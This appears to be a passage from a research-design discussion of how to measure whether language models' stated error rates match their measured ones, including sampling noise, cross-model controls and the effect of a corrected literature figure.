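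The measured rate has to be an average over repeated attempts. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes confidence in a single response from the expected success rate on a question, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the true error rate on every task is 20%, a stated rate of exactly 20% will still differ from the rate measured over 100 attempts by about three points on average, because of sampling noise. The researchers should subtract this noise, or at least report it, before treating a small value of D as a failure.

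They would also need to ask every model the same questions about AI in general, and to measure each model's errors separately. The results could distinguish several effects. If the uncorrected literature raised the stated error rates but didn't change the measured ones, it would have affected the model's description of itself but not its performance. If both rates changed, D could stay the same even though the model had become worse. If a model's stated rates fitted the other models' errors as closely as its own, they would reflect general knowledge about AI rather than knowledge of itself.

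Correcting the literature might not reduce D at all. Even a perfectly accurate account of the 40% hallucination rate wouldn't show how often a newer model will make such errors. The corrected text could still help the newer model attribute the figure to an older system. To test that, the researchers could allow "I don't know my own error rate" as an answer and count how often the models give it.
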